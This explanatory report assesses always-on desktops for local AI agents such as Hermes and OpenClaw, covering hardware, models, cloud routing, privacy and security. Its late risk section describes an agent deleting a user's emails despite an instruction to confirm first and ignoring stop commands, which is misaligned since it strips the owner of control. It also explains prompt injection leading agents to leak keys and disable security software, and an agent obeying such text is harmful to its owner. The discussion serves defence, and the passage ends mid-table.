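The main advantage of a desktop that stays on is availability. Walker argues that an owner can take a laptop on a trip, or use it for something else, while the desktop keeps running agents and scheduled jobs. That is a good reason for someone who carries a laptop around and wants a local model available at all hours. It matters much less to someone whose laptop stays at home, or whose agent uses a cloud model and can therefore run on a far simpler computer.

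### How the makers promote desktops and laptops

In the launch release carried by TechPowerUp, ASUS calls the GR1X an "always-on home for local AI agents" and says agents work best when they run continuously, have access to local files and apps, and use large models without per-token fees. Of these, only continuous running favours a desktop over a laptop, because a ProArt P16 laptop with the same chip and memory also has its owner's files on it and runs the same models without fees.

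MSI aims the EdgeMesa more at offices, presenting it as a base for always-on assistants. Its examples include voice control, automated document processing and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages in the owner's documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Several people might want these services throughout the day, so a fixed machine would suit them better than one person's laptop.

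The same companies also promote the laptops for agents. In June NVIDIA described the whole RTX Spark range as "purpose-built for personal agents", and ASUS (2026) used the same phrase for its ProArt laptops and mini PC. Agents were also a major theme of the laptops' own presentation, according to Windows Central's *ASUS ProArt P16 and P14 N1X bring workstation‑class power*. On its product page, NVIDIA promotes agents for every RTX Spark PC but promises "24/7" operation only for the desktops. The makers promise that an agent can run for more hours on a desktop, but they don't identify anything it can do there that it couldn't do on a laptop with the same memory.

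### How an always-on agent works

An always-on agent consists of several programs, and most of them do very little computing.

The exception is the model server, which loads the model into memory and waits for requests at a network address. In NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, the user sets up this server, gives its address to OpenClaw and starts OpenClaw's background program, the Gateway. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's cloud service, so switching an agent between a local and a cloud model mostly means changing the address.

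The agent software sends a request to this server at every turn of the agent's loop. Each request includes a list of available tools, and the model replies with either an answer or a call to one of them. A task with 12 tool calls, made one at a time, therefore takes 13 model requests. The tools are mostly ordinary programs that read files, run commands or open web pages, and they run on the main processor.

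The model keeps nothing between requests, so the agent software saves notes to disk and puts them into later prompts. Hermes also writes reusable instructions, called skills, for jobs it has done before. But a scheduled Hermes job starts without the context of the owner's current chat, so Nous Research advises users to put everything the agent needs into the job's prompt. A prompt like "Do the same with the new files" would fail because it depends on the earlier chat.

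A scheduler lets an agent start work when nobody is there. In Hermes, a background gateway looks for due jobs every 60 seconds, according to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. The owner can ask in plain language for a news summary "every morning at 9am", and Hermes creates the job. OpenClaw has a similar scheduler and can also start a job when an email arrives or another program sends a signal. Its heartbeat feature runs the model every 30 minutes by default to look for anything that needs attention, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. If each of those 48 daily checks took 20 seconds, the graphics processor would be busy with them for 16 minutes a day.

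The last part is a channel to the owner, usually a messaging app such as Telegram, WhatsApp or Signal. The owner sends a message from a phone, and the gateway at home receives it and replies through the same app. These messages pass through the messaging company's servers, even though ASUS promises that data stays on the machine when the model runs locally. The messaging company can read them unless the app encrypts them end to end.

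Hermes and OpenClaw can run a script on a schedule without using the model and send its output to the owner, for instance when a disk is nearly full. A job can also combine a script with the model, as in a Nous Research example where a script collects cryptocurrency prices every hour and the model reports only notable movements.

### The agent software on offer

ASUS promotes Hermes more than any other agent for its RTX Spark machines, through a partnership with Nous Research. Hermes runs directly on Windows and works with desktop apps, the command line and local files. It can also operate MuseTree and the image and video tool ComfyUI. Its one-click setup, which NVIDIA described in September, detects the graphics processor, chooses a suitable model and starts a server for it.

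OpenClaw has a Windows app that does much the same on Nvidia graphics processors with at least 24 GB of memory, though RTX Spark support was still planned when OpenClaw described the feature. OpenClaw can also run through Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows. Nvidia's OpenClaw guide covers this setup. Nvidia suggests using OpenClaw for tasks such as chasing project updates by email and combining web searches with local files in a report.

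NemoClaw is Nvidia's ready-made setup for running an agent such as Hermes in a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can access. In June, Nvidia offered it for Linux and WSL. ASUS advertises that GR1X owners can run agents without a separate Linux environment. That is true of Hermes, but installing the June version of NemoClaw on the GR1X requires WSL.

Zenni Claw, from ASUS, is for people who don't want to set up any of this. It offers guided tasks, which ASUS says include a morning briefing, scheduled digests of chosen topics and alerts about cheap flights. It divides its work between the PC and the cloud, and some of the cloud features may require the owner's own account with a model provider, according to The Gadgeteer. The Gadgeteer also cautioned that a demonstration can't show how reliable the software is from day to day. ASUS offers Zenni Claw on many ordinary computers, including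 the Zenbook DUO and several ExpertBook laptops, so it isn't a reason to buy an RTX Spark machine.

### Using several PCs at home

An agent can split a large task among subagents, each with its own prompt and loop of model requests. On one PC, those requests compete for the same graphics processor. Nvidia's PAIR software can spread them across several.

The owner installs PAIR on each computer and approves the pairing, and the computers then communicate over encrypted connections. NVIDIA explains that PAIR takes over the network port that a model server such as Ollama normally uses, so the agent can keep sending requests to the same address. For each request, PAIR looks for a computer that is online, has the exact model and isn't too busy, then passes that computer's reply back to the agent. Version 1.0.0 also supports llama.cpp, the engine behind the one-click setup in Hermes, according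 to NVIDIA's *Route independent local AI requests across paired systems*.

In Nvidia's demonstration, five Hermes subagents sorted an invented household inbox. The work took 18 minutes on average on an RTX Spark laptop, and it took 8 minutes and 48 seconds when the laptop shared it with a DGX Spark and a PC with an RTX 5090. Nvidia calls the test unofficial, and it is weak evidence for PAIR because the RTX 5090 PC might have finished sooner by itself. The RTX 5090 has about six times the laptop's memory bandwidth and enough memory for a four-bit version of the 35-billion-parameter model in the test. Nvidia gives no time for that PC alone.

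An always-on desktop makes PAIR more dependable because, as Nvidia points out, it stays available to other computers, whereas a laptop may sleep or leave the network. But PAIR works only on the local network, so a travelling owner would message the agent at home and have it do the work there.

### An example night

Suppose a designer copies 140 PDFs and a Blender animation to a desktop in the evening. The agent must file the PDFs by subject, render the animation and report by seven. The PDFs average 2,000 tokens each. A dense 27-billion-parameter model reads them at an assumed 1,000 tokens per second and writes at 22 tokens per second, its theoretical maximum. For each PDF, it generates 500 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer.

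| Time | Step | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30 | The owner sends instructions by phone and the agent schedules the jobs | Graphics processor, briefly |
| 23:00 | A script lists the new PDFs and sets aside exact duplicates | A computer that is awake |
| 23:05 | The model reads each PDF and chooses a name and folder | Graphics processor, about 70 minutes |
| 00:15 | A script moves the PDFs and starts Blender | A computer that is awake |
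| 00:15 | Blender renders 720 frames at 30 seconds each | Graphics processor, 6 hours |
| 06:15 | A script checks for missing frames and joins the rest into a video | A computer that is awake |
| 06:20 | The model writes a 400-token report | Graphics processor, under a minute |
| 07:00 | The gateway sends the report to the owner's phone | A computer that is awake and online |

Rendering the animation makes the best use of the hardware. A cloud language model could sort the PDFs without any local graphics processor, and a smaller local model might do it on an ordinary PC with more mistakes, but neither could render the animation. The render hardly needs an agent, though, because a scheduled command could start Blender just as well. The agent helps by letting the owner arrange the whole night's work in one message and by explaining in the morning what happened.

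OpenClaw's default time limits would also interrupt this plan. Its scheduler stops an isolated agent job after 60 minutes and a command after 10, so the model would stop with PDFs left to sort, and Blender would stop after about 20 frames. The owner would need to raise both limits before going to bed.

### Would a laptop do?

A P16 could do the same work if it stayed plugged in and awake. If Nvidia's 15% estimate applies to Blender, the render would take the laptop 6 hours and 54 minutes and finish at about 07:10, so the report would be slightly late.

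A desktop can keep an agent running while its owner is out. Nick Launches (2026) points out in a guide to running Hermes on a server that an agent on a laptop stops when the lid closes. Windows can keep a laptop running with the lid shut, but running it in a closed bag is a bad idea because it gets hot.

How much this matters depends on the job. Hermes runs a missed clock-time job late if the delay is no more than half the interval between runs, up to a maximum of two hours. A daily briefing due at 07:00 would still run if the laptop woke at 08:30, but not if it woke at 09:30. The owner can extend the limit to 24 hours. If the agent can't reach its model because the laptop's Wi-Fi hasn't reconnected after waking, Hermes retries a recurring job after 5, 15 and 30 minutes.

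A laptop is therefore good enough for news digests, filing and most other work that can wait until morning. It is a poor choice for an agent that has to answer messages while its owner is on a train, or watch for a cheap fare that may be gone in twenty minutes.

### Would a cheaper computer do?

If the model runs in the cloud, the part of the agent that stays on needs almost no computing power. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists "a $5 VPS" among the places where Hermes can run. A VPS, or virtual private server, is a rented share of a computer in a data center. DigitalOcean's *Hermes Agent* (2026) describes a rented server with Hermes already installed.

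A rented server can't access files on the owner's home network unless the owner uploads them or opens a connection. A basic mini PC at home avoids that problem, and it can stay on and run the same scheduler and tools, but it can't run a large local model at a useful speed. The reasons to pay for an RTX Spark desktop are privacy and the absence of token fees, both of which come from running the model locally.

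The agent and the model can also run on different computers. Before a scheduled job, OpenClaw checks that the local model server is responding, whether that server is on the same computer or elsewhere on the home network. A household with a suitable gaming PC could run the model on it and the agent on a cheap computer, as long as the gaming PC was awake when a job was due.

Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC benchmarks* called the mini PC brilliant after a week of use but considered the "AI tax" optional for most people. The strongest remaining argument for a separate machine is that the agent doesn't have to share memory with its owner's other work. A model that uses 30 GB of a 64 GB laptop's memory leaves about half for everything else, all day. Memory bandwidth is just as scarce, because a dense model can use nearly all of it while generating text. A game or video editor on the same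 PC would therefore slow the agent down and run worse itself. The desktop's better cooling also helps if the agent starts long renders every night.

These benefits depend on using the desktop as a second PC. Nvidia also promotes it for gaming and creative work, and an owner who uses it that way has the same conflict as on a laptop. But an agent on a separate machine can't access the laptop's files and apps, although ASUS lists access to local files among the conditions agents need. The owner has to share or sync the relevant folders first.

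### Windows updates and restarts

Windows receives security updates every month, and they usually require a restart. At ten minutes a month, restarts would take only two hours a year, but they could interrupt an agent's work. Windows avoids automatic restarts during "active hours", a period of up to 18 hours a day. It can set this period automatically based on when someone uses the PC, which may leave restarts for the night, when an agent is busy. The designer in the example could set active hours from 18:00 to 12:00, so that Windows would restart in the afternoon.

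Hermes and OpenClaw both keep their schedules through a restart, but a job that was running is harder to recover. Hermes marks an abandoned run as "unknown" and doesn't repeat it automatically. This is sensible because the agent may already have sent an email or moved half the files, but the owner has to work out what is left to do. On startup, OpenClaw reschedules overdue isolated jobs so that they don't all run while it is still connecting to its messaging channels. A Blender render that saves each frame as a separate image loses only the frame in progress, but something still has to restart it.

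The agent's programs also have to restart automatically. Hermes installs its gateway as a user service and documents a way to start it at boot, before anyone signs in, only for Linux. On Windows, a user's programs generally don't start until that user signs in. Windows can sign the owner in automatically after an update and lock the screen, but this doesn't cover a restart after a power cut. An agent inside WSL needs its own startup task because Windows doesn't launch WSL automatically.

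A model server that fails to start is easy to miss. OpenClaw records each affected job as skipped, but sends repeated alerts about skipped jobs only if the owner has turned them on. Before relying on the machine, an owner can restart it, leave it at the sign-in screen and message the agent from a phone. If the agent doesn't reply, it won't come back online after an unattended restart.

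## What can an agent do with a model that fits in the machine?

The models that fit can probably handle routine agent work, such as sorting files and calling tools, but they are likely to fail more often than the best cloud models on long or difficult tasks. A 64 GB desktop can hold models with around 30 billion parameters or somewhat more. The 120-billion-parameter models that Nvidia and ASUS advertise need the 128 GB version.

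### What fits in 64 GB and in 128 GB

The graphics processor can use at most 48 GB in a 64 GB desktop and 96 GB in a 128 GB one. Counting the scaling factors, each parameter in Nvidia's NVFP4 format takes about 4.5 bits, so

memory in GB = parameters in billions × 4.5 ÷ 8

At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 120-billion-parameter model needs 67.5 GB, more than all the memory in the smaller desktop. At three bits, it would need 45 GB, but that would leave only 3 GB for the context and reduce accuracy further. The 4.5-bit version fits on a 128 GB machine with 28.5 GB to spare, once the owner raises the graphics processor's default memory limit of 62 GB.

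US buyers had to check the memory size on launch day. ASUS promised 120-billion-parameter models on the GR1X in a release carried by TechPowerUp, but the GR1X's first five US listings, at ASUS's own shop, Best Buy, Central Computers and Micro Center, were all for 64 GB versions. Ackerman was already testing a 128 GB EdgeMesa, though, and ten days after launch Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) listed a starting price for 128 GB RTX Spark machines in the makers' US stores.

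The table applies the formula to open-weight models that Nvidia promoted or used in examples during 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Size at 4.5 bits | Smallest desktop that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | All | 15 GB | 64 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | – | 17 GB | 64 GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | A small part | 17 GB | 64 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 67 GB | 128 GB |
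| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 67.5 GB | 128 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 160 GB | None |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 223 GB | None |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1 trillion | 32 billion | 563 GB | None |

NVIDIA also lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model from August, for a single DGX Spark, so it should suit a 128 GB desktop as well.

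The strongest open-weight models are far too large for these machines. When NVIDIA compared models on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests agents on computer tasks, DeepSeek V4 did best overall, while Kimi K2.6 was better suited to machine learning tasks and Qwen3.5 397B to mathematics and science. None of the three fits in 128 GB at four bits per weight, and Kimi K2.6 would need more than four times that much memory.

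Extra memory doesn't speed up a model that already fits. StorageReview compared 64 GB and 128 GB versions of a Dell Linux desktop with the GB10 chip and found that they ran equally fast until the workload needed more than 58.8 GB, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). Someone who plans to use only Qwen3.8-27B can therefore buy the 64 GB version and still have about 33 GB for context. They could use some of that space for an eight-bit copy of the model, which would be more accurate but generate text at roughly half the speed.

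### How much memory the context takes

In each layer of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, every token produces a "key" and a "value". The key helps the model work out how relevant that token is to later ones, and the value holds the information it passes on to them. The software stores both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new token. The cache's size is

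2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several parallel units in a layer that look for relationships between tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a conventional model from 2025, has 64 layers and eight key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, it needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes of memory for every token of context, or about a quarter of a megabyte. A context of 32,768 tokens takes 8.6 GB, and one of 131,072 takes 34 GB, nearly twice as much as the four-bit model. On a 64 GB desktop, the graphics processor's 48 GB could hold the four-bit model and a context of about 110,000 tokens.

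An agent that splits its work among subagents needs a separate cache for each. Caches for eight subagents with 32,768 tokens each would take 69 GB, plus 18 GB for a shared copy of the model. That fits within the larger desktop's 96 GB limit. On the smaller one, the owner would have to run fewer subagents or give them shorter contexts. Many programs can also store the cache at one byte per number, which halves its size with a small loss of accuracy.

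Other designs need much less memory for the cache. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has 36 layers, but half of them attend to only the last 128 tokens, so their caches stop growing at that length. The other 18 layers each have eight key-value heads with 64 numbers per head, and together they need about 37 kilobytes per token. A full context of 131,072 tokens takes 4.8 GB, a seventh of what Qwen3-32B needs, although gpt-oss-120b has more than three times as many parameters.

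### The 1-million-token claim

ASUS says the GR1X supports models with 120 billion parameters and "up to 1 million tokens of context". It made the same claim about its RTX Spark laptops and mini PC as a group, according to Techedt's *ASUS brings NVIDIA RTX Spark to ProArt laptops and Mini PC*. ASUS does not name a model in the claim. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepts only 131,072 tokens, and a model with a cache like Qwen3-32B's would need 262 GB to cache a million tokens.

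The most likely basis is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and a context window of 1 million tokens. It stores most of its information about earlier text in Mamba layers, which update a fixed-size summary with each token. Only a few layers use standard attention, which needs a cache that grows with the text. If a model had eight such layers, each with two key-value heads of 128 numbers, the cache for 1 million tokens would take about 8 GB. Adding 67.5 GB of parameters would bring the total to about 76 GB.

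The claim is therefore plausible for a 128 GB desktop but impossible for a 64 GB one at four bits. Filling a million-token context would take nearly 17 minutes at an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, though the desktop could keep the results and read only new text afterwards.

A model can overlook a clause in a contract even when the whole contract fits in its context window, so a long context does not guarantee the "precision and accuracy" that ASUS also says it gives agents working through large projects.

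### How well the models score as agents

PinchBench measures how well language models perform in OpenClaw, so it tests roughly what the makers expect people to do with these desktops. Nemotron 3 Super scored 85.6% on it in March, which made it the best open model in its class, according to NVIDIA.

Nvidia claims "frontier-level accuracy" on the same benchmark for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which is a quarter of the size. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and most people can use one only through the cloud. In the same post, Nvidia describes an always-on agent that still uses a frontier model to plan and direct the work, while models like Lightning do narrower jobs such as reviewing code, watching security alerts and answering billing questions.

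Two of Nvidia's partners made more direct comparisons with frontier models, though both tested a cheaper model combined with a frontier model. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, used 145 tasks, including customer support conversations, investigations of computer faults and work across email and messaging apps. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, used its own benchmark of professional programming tasks.

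| Test | What ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | Nemotron 3 Super alone | 85.6% |
| LangChain's 145 tasks | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with Claude Opus 4.8 for 7% of calls | About 6 points below Opus 4.8 alone |
| Cognition's FrontierCode Main | Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 5 | 50.6%, within 2.8 points of Opus 5 alone |

The LangChain result is the most useful to a desktop owner because Lightning fits in either machine. The six-point gap on 145 tasks amounts to about nine more failures per run. An agent that used Lightning alone would probably fail more often than that, since the 7% of calls that went to Claude came from conversations where Lightning was doing poorly. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.8, including Opus 5, so the gap to the best current models may be wider.

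Small differences in accuracy between models add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 13 model requests and any mistake spoils it. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes 88% of such tasks, while one that gets each one right 95% of the time completes only 51%. Agents do better when they notice and correct an error, as a coding agent can when a test fails, but an error such as filing a letter in the wrong folder is harder to notice.

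### Tests of agents on RTX Spark machines

Token speeds and vendors' benchmark scores don't measure how much useful work an owner gets from one of these machines. Łysoń, who writes for the Polish technology site CHIP, built the benchmark for the 64 GB GR1X to find out how much correct work the machine completes in a given time. It checks whether answers are correct and code works, and also covers document work and the behaviour of agents. It also compares answers with and without extra reasoning, which can improve an answer but makes it slower.

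That measure needs careful reading when nobody is watching the agent. Suppose, for example, that two models work through similar tasks for eight hours.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share done correctly | 60% | 90% |
| Correct results | 72 | 43 |
| Wrong results | 48 | 5 |

The smaller model does more correct work per hour, but in the morning its owner finds 48 mistakes mixed in with 72 good results. It is the better choice only if a program can find the mistakes, as with code that must pass a test. For filing or bookkeeping, most people would prefer the larger model.

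Łysoń's title calls the GR1X the computer of the future that almost nobody needs today. Tom's Guide also gave a verdict, after a week-long test that included a local agent. Both verdicts are about whether the machine is worth buying, and neither shows how reliable its agents are.

In an earlier experiment, described in *W pełni lokalne AI do firmy*, Łysoń (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on a 128 GB ProArt P16 laptop and gave an agent six invoices and 29 company documents. The agent had to use several files together, because checking an invoice can mean comparing it with the order, looking for a signed amendment and taking account of a change in purchasing rules.

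The model could choose among tools to list documents, read a file, search the archive and save a report. A Python script carried out each action and could refuse a forbidden one. Łysoń had to write that logic separately, partly from an older university project, because the model and Nvidia's software didn't provide an accounting program. At the end, Łysoń disconnected the internet to test whether the agent could still analyse documents and make decisions.

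The same experiment should be possible on a 64 GB desktop, because the model needs only about 15 GB. But six invoices are too few to show how often an agent makes mistakes. Even if an agent handled all six correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. Łysoń points out in the GR1X review that a model can answer the same request differently each time, so a fair test has to repeat its tasks. LangChain ran its 145 tasks five times.

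Speed limits the work too. Voltgrid News reports that in StorageReview's test, the GR1X generated 13.1 tokens per second with a four-bit Qwen3.8-27B. At that rate, sorting the designer's 140 PDFs would take about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 70 minutes at the theoretical 22 tokens per second. With eight requests at once, the GR1X generated 40 tokens per second in total. The PDFs don't depend on one another, so an agent that sorted eight at a time could finish in about 40 minutes. An agent investigating a single problem can't divide its work this way when each step depends on the previous result.

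### How Switchyard combines local and cloud models

Switchyard is free Nvidia software that sends each of an agent's requests to a suitable model. It was available in Hermes by the time the desktops launched. Walker says everyday tasks are meant to run on the PC and "advanced reasoning" in the cloud.

Switchyard offers several ways to decide where a request goes, which NVIDIA explains in its guide for developers:

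- An escalation router starts every conversation with the cheaper model. Another language model acts as a judge and checks progress after each turn. If the agent keeps making errors, repeats itself or drifts from the task, the router moves the conversation to the stronger model. LangChain tested this method.
- A stage router looks at what the agent's tools have just done. Serious errors or a long search without progress lead to the stronger model, while steady editing after successful tests leads to the cheaper one. If the signs are unclear, it can ask a judge.
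- A classifier judges the request at the start, for example by topic, and keeps the same model for later turns.
- A prefill router uses the internal state of a language model that has just read the request to predict how likely each available model is to succeed. The owner or developer has to train it first. It then weighs the prediction against cost and speed.

For Łysoń's invoices, an escalation router would start with Qwen3.8-27B on the PC. The local model might match five invoices to their orders, then alternate repeatedly between two contradictory amendments for the sixth. The judge would detect the repetition, and a cloud model would take over.

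Splitting work between a local model and a cloud model suits an always-on agent because much of its work is repetitive. The local model can handle OpenClaw's 48 daily heartbeat checks, most of which find nothing to do, while the cloud model handles the rare email that needs careful thought. If the internet connection fails, the local model has to handle the hard cases too.

### What this does to the privacy and cost claims

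Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls the AI on RTX Spark "unmetered intelligence". Ackerman explains this as no subscription, no fee per token and data that stays on the machine. This is true of an agent whose model always runs locally, but of only part of the work of an agent that uses Switchyard.

Nvidia carefully limits its privacy and cost claims to local processing. Walker promises privacy for "locally processed code and files" and no per-token charges "for those tasks". In a guide to Hermes on Nvidia's site, the promise of private conversations and no continuing cloud costs likewise applies when the agent and its model run entirely on the owner's hardware. ASUS is less careful in its release, saying that personal data stays on the machine "because there's no upload to the cloud", then offering a choice of local, cloud and hybrid operation in the next paragraph.

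Even if an agent sends few of its requests to the cloud, those requests can contain much of the user's private text, because each one normally includes the relevant history. If an agent reads ten bank statements, one per request, and gets stuck on the last, only one request in ten goes to the cloud model, but it may contain all ten statements. The escalation router also tends to act late in a task, when the history is long.

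Switchyard's standard methods choose a model by difficulty, cost and similar signals, but they don't check whether a document is confidential. A complicated tax return could therefore be sent to the cloud because it is likely to confuse a small model, even though it is very private. If the judge runs in the cloud, it may also receive private text at every turn, even when the local model finishes the job. Developers can write their own routing rules, for instance to keep everything from a certain folder on the PC.

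Perplexity, an AI search company, makes an agent called Portable Computer that can pass difficult parts of a task to a cloud model but asks for permission before it sends any content, according to NVIDIA. This gives the owner control during the day, but overnight the agent has to wait for an answer or use only the local model. In September it ran only on Linux, with a Windows version still to come.

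Switchyard reduces cloud fees without removing them. LangChain's agent cost 74% less than one that used only Opus 4.8, so about a quarter of the bill remained even though only 7% of the calls went to Claude. Some of that remainder may be the smaller model's fees, which an RTX Spark owner would replace with electricity costs. In NVIDIA's own tests, Switchyard cut the cost of a task to nearly a third of what it cost with Opus 4.8 alone. Savings were smaller at two other partners, 58% at the finance company Ramp and 27% at the consultancy Classmethod. The savings depend on how often tasks are too hard for the cheaper model, so an owner can't predict them from someone else's workload.

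Owners who mainly want privacy can turn off the cloud models and accept more failures. Those who also want to use cloud models can run two agents, one limited to the local model for bank statements and medical letters, and another that uses Switchyard for public web research. This keeps the documents private only if the second agent can't open the first one's files.

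## What are the risks of an agent that runs unattended, and what limits them?

Running the model locally determines where the owner's data is processed, but it doesn't limit what the agent does. An agent with access to files, a mailbox and a payment card can delete the wrong folder, send an embarrassing message or buy the wrong ticket. It can also follow instructions that a stranger has put in an email. Nvidia and Microsoft both offer software that confines agents, but in November 2026 the owner of an RTX Spark desktop couldn't assume that it was protecting any particular agent.

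### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text it is working on as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the two parts and train the model to distinguish them, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text that looks like an instruction where the model will read it.

An attacker can give an agent commands without contacting it. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes commands hidden in a document that take effect when the user asks for a summary. A web page can also contain text that people can't see but an agent can read. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that OpenClaw was highly likely to carry out such commands, including sending private login keys to an attacker and shutting down security software,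 unless a filter checked the meaning of incoming text. Filtering by keyword wasn't enough, probably because an attacker can word the same request in many ways.

A guideline called the Rule of Two helps to identify risky agents. It lists three conditions, and an agent should meet at most two of them:

- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems.
- It can change things outside itself, for example by sending a message.

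OpenClaw meets all three conditions by design, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). Any agent that sorts an inbox and replies to people also meets them, because strangers can write to it, it can read private mail and it can send messages. An agent that only summarises the inbox on the owner's screen, and can't send or delete anything, meets two.

The same paper cites an audit in which OpenClaw scored only 57% for robustness against prompt injection. If that means 43% of attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends five emails has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the result also depends on the model, but a defence that works most of the time still gives weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

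### What changes when nobody is watching

An unattended agent has more time to do damage before anyone notices. At the 13 tokens per second that StorageReview measured on the GR1X, a 50-token command takes about four seconds to write. An agent that deleted one email per command could delete 200 in 13 minutes and about 7,500 in an eight-hour night. A single command that runs a script could delete them all at once.

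If the agent has to ask for permission overnight, the job waits until the owner answers, but if the owner approves everything in advance, nobody checks the risky steps. A compromise is to let the agent do only what the owner can undo, which excludes payments and sent messages because they are much harder to take back. The agent can still write drafts and move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and the owner can review both in the morning.

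An always-on agent also gives attackers more opportunities. It may read new mail every half hour, even while its owner sleeps. It saves notes for later jobs, so a hostile instruction that gets into those notes could affect its work long after the owner deletes the original email.

### What went wrong in 2026

ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* describes a widely reported accident on a small desktop, a Mac mini. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an overfull inbox to delete or archive. Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails anyway. It ignored commands to stop that Yue sent from a phone, so Yue had to run to the Mac mini to stop it, which an owner away from home couldn't have done.

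Çıtak (2026) reports a loss of more than 200 emails and says the large inbox had triggered a process that removed the safety instruction. This sounds like compaction, in which agent software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room in the context window. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it. An agent that works through a large inbox overnight is more likely to trigger compaction than one that does a short task, so its most important rules shouldn't exist only in the prompt.

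Other cases involved ordinary security failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes AI-generated summaries of news reports about AI incidents. One summary, *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), describes more than 1,800 exposed OpenClaw installations that leaked passwords and the keys to online services. Another, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), reported in February that there were ways to bypass OpenClaw's login check and plant malicious text in its logs. Meta was among the companies that banned the software.

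Developers can fix flaws like these with an update. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) lists several security notices that the project published in February. One was about a flaw that let an attacker choose an address for the agent's tools to contact, and another was about a way to escape the container meant to confine the agent. The paper links both to specific code changes. A third was about instructions that could pass from one session to another. Updates help only if the owner installs them, which is easy to forget on an unattended machine.

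*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) reports on a search of more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, which found 162 relevant to security, with 1,787 comments. From these posts and from security reports on GitHub, the researchers identified 521 instances of 59 known types of weakness. Most involved poor access control, exposed private data, injection or unsafe execution of commands. These counts don't measure how often an owner will have a problem, because people are more likely to post when something goes wrong. The study suggests that fixing individual bugs won't be enough, since the same mistake of trusting the wrong input recurs throughout the software.

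### How Windows confines agents

Microsoft's main safeguard is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which it introduced as an early preview on 2 June in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). An agent's developer or a company's IT department lists the files and network addresses the agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. The agent doesn't control the list, so a forgotten instruction or a hostile email can't change it.

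In Microsoft's example, an agent that updates a website may edit the site's files and read the server's settings, but not change those settings. If the agent tries to change them to finish faster, Windows should block the change.

MXC offers two main kinds of isolation. Process isolation puts a boundary around one program, such as code the model has just written. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account and separates it from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. Windows can then attribute the agent's actions to that account, which helps the owner tell whether a person or the agent moved a file. Microsoft planned the first version of session isolation for background work only, so it wouldn't suit an agent that has to operate Photoshop on screen.

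Microsoft made MXC generally available in October, before the desktops went on sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared onstage with Satya Nadella at Microsoft's Windows event that month and called agents without MXC a "nonstarter" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*). But MXC is a toolkit that developers have to build into their agents, and Windows doesn't automatically put every installed agent inside it.

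According to Microsoft, OpenClaw was already using MXC on Windows in June, while Hermes was planning to. 快科技's *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October release, again names OpenClaw, along with OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Some monitoring tools were not ready in October. Microsoft said that Entra, its identity service for organisations, would "soon" help distinguish agents from people, and that Agent 365 would let IT departments monitor agents on PCs. These are business products and will do little for someone with one desktop at home.

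Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program included with Windows, also looks for prompt injection. Microsoft said in June that this protection was available to all Windows customers, but gave no detection rate.

### What OpenShell adds

OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source software for running an agent in a sandbox. On Windows it uses MXC to enforce the boundary and adds rules the user can set. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that can edit and test freely in one project but cannot access the rest of the computer. These limits reduce the need for approvals, which is useful overnight. Nvidia also promises that OpenShell can choose between local and cloud models according to the user's privacy rules, and disguise personal information before a request goes to the cloud.

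OpenShell reached Windows users later than the June announcements suggested. The Decoder reported that Hermes and OpenClaw had already integrated it, but NVIDIA wrote at the time that they "will" do so. On 1 December, two weeks after the desktops launched, Delgado announced that Perplexity's Windows app would get OpenShell later that week, as a beta. Delgado also mentioned Arc, a desktop agent that the business software company ServiceNow built on OpenShell from the start.

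| | What it isolates or checks | Who sets the rules | What it records | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
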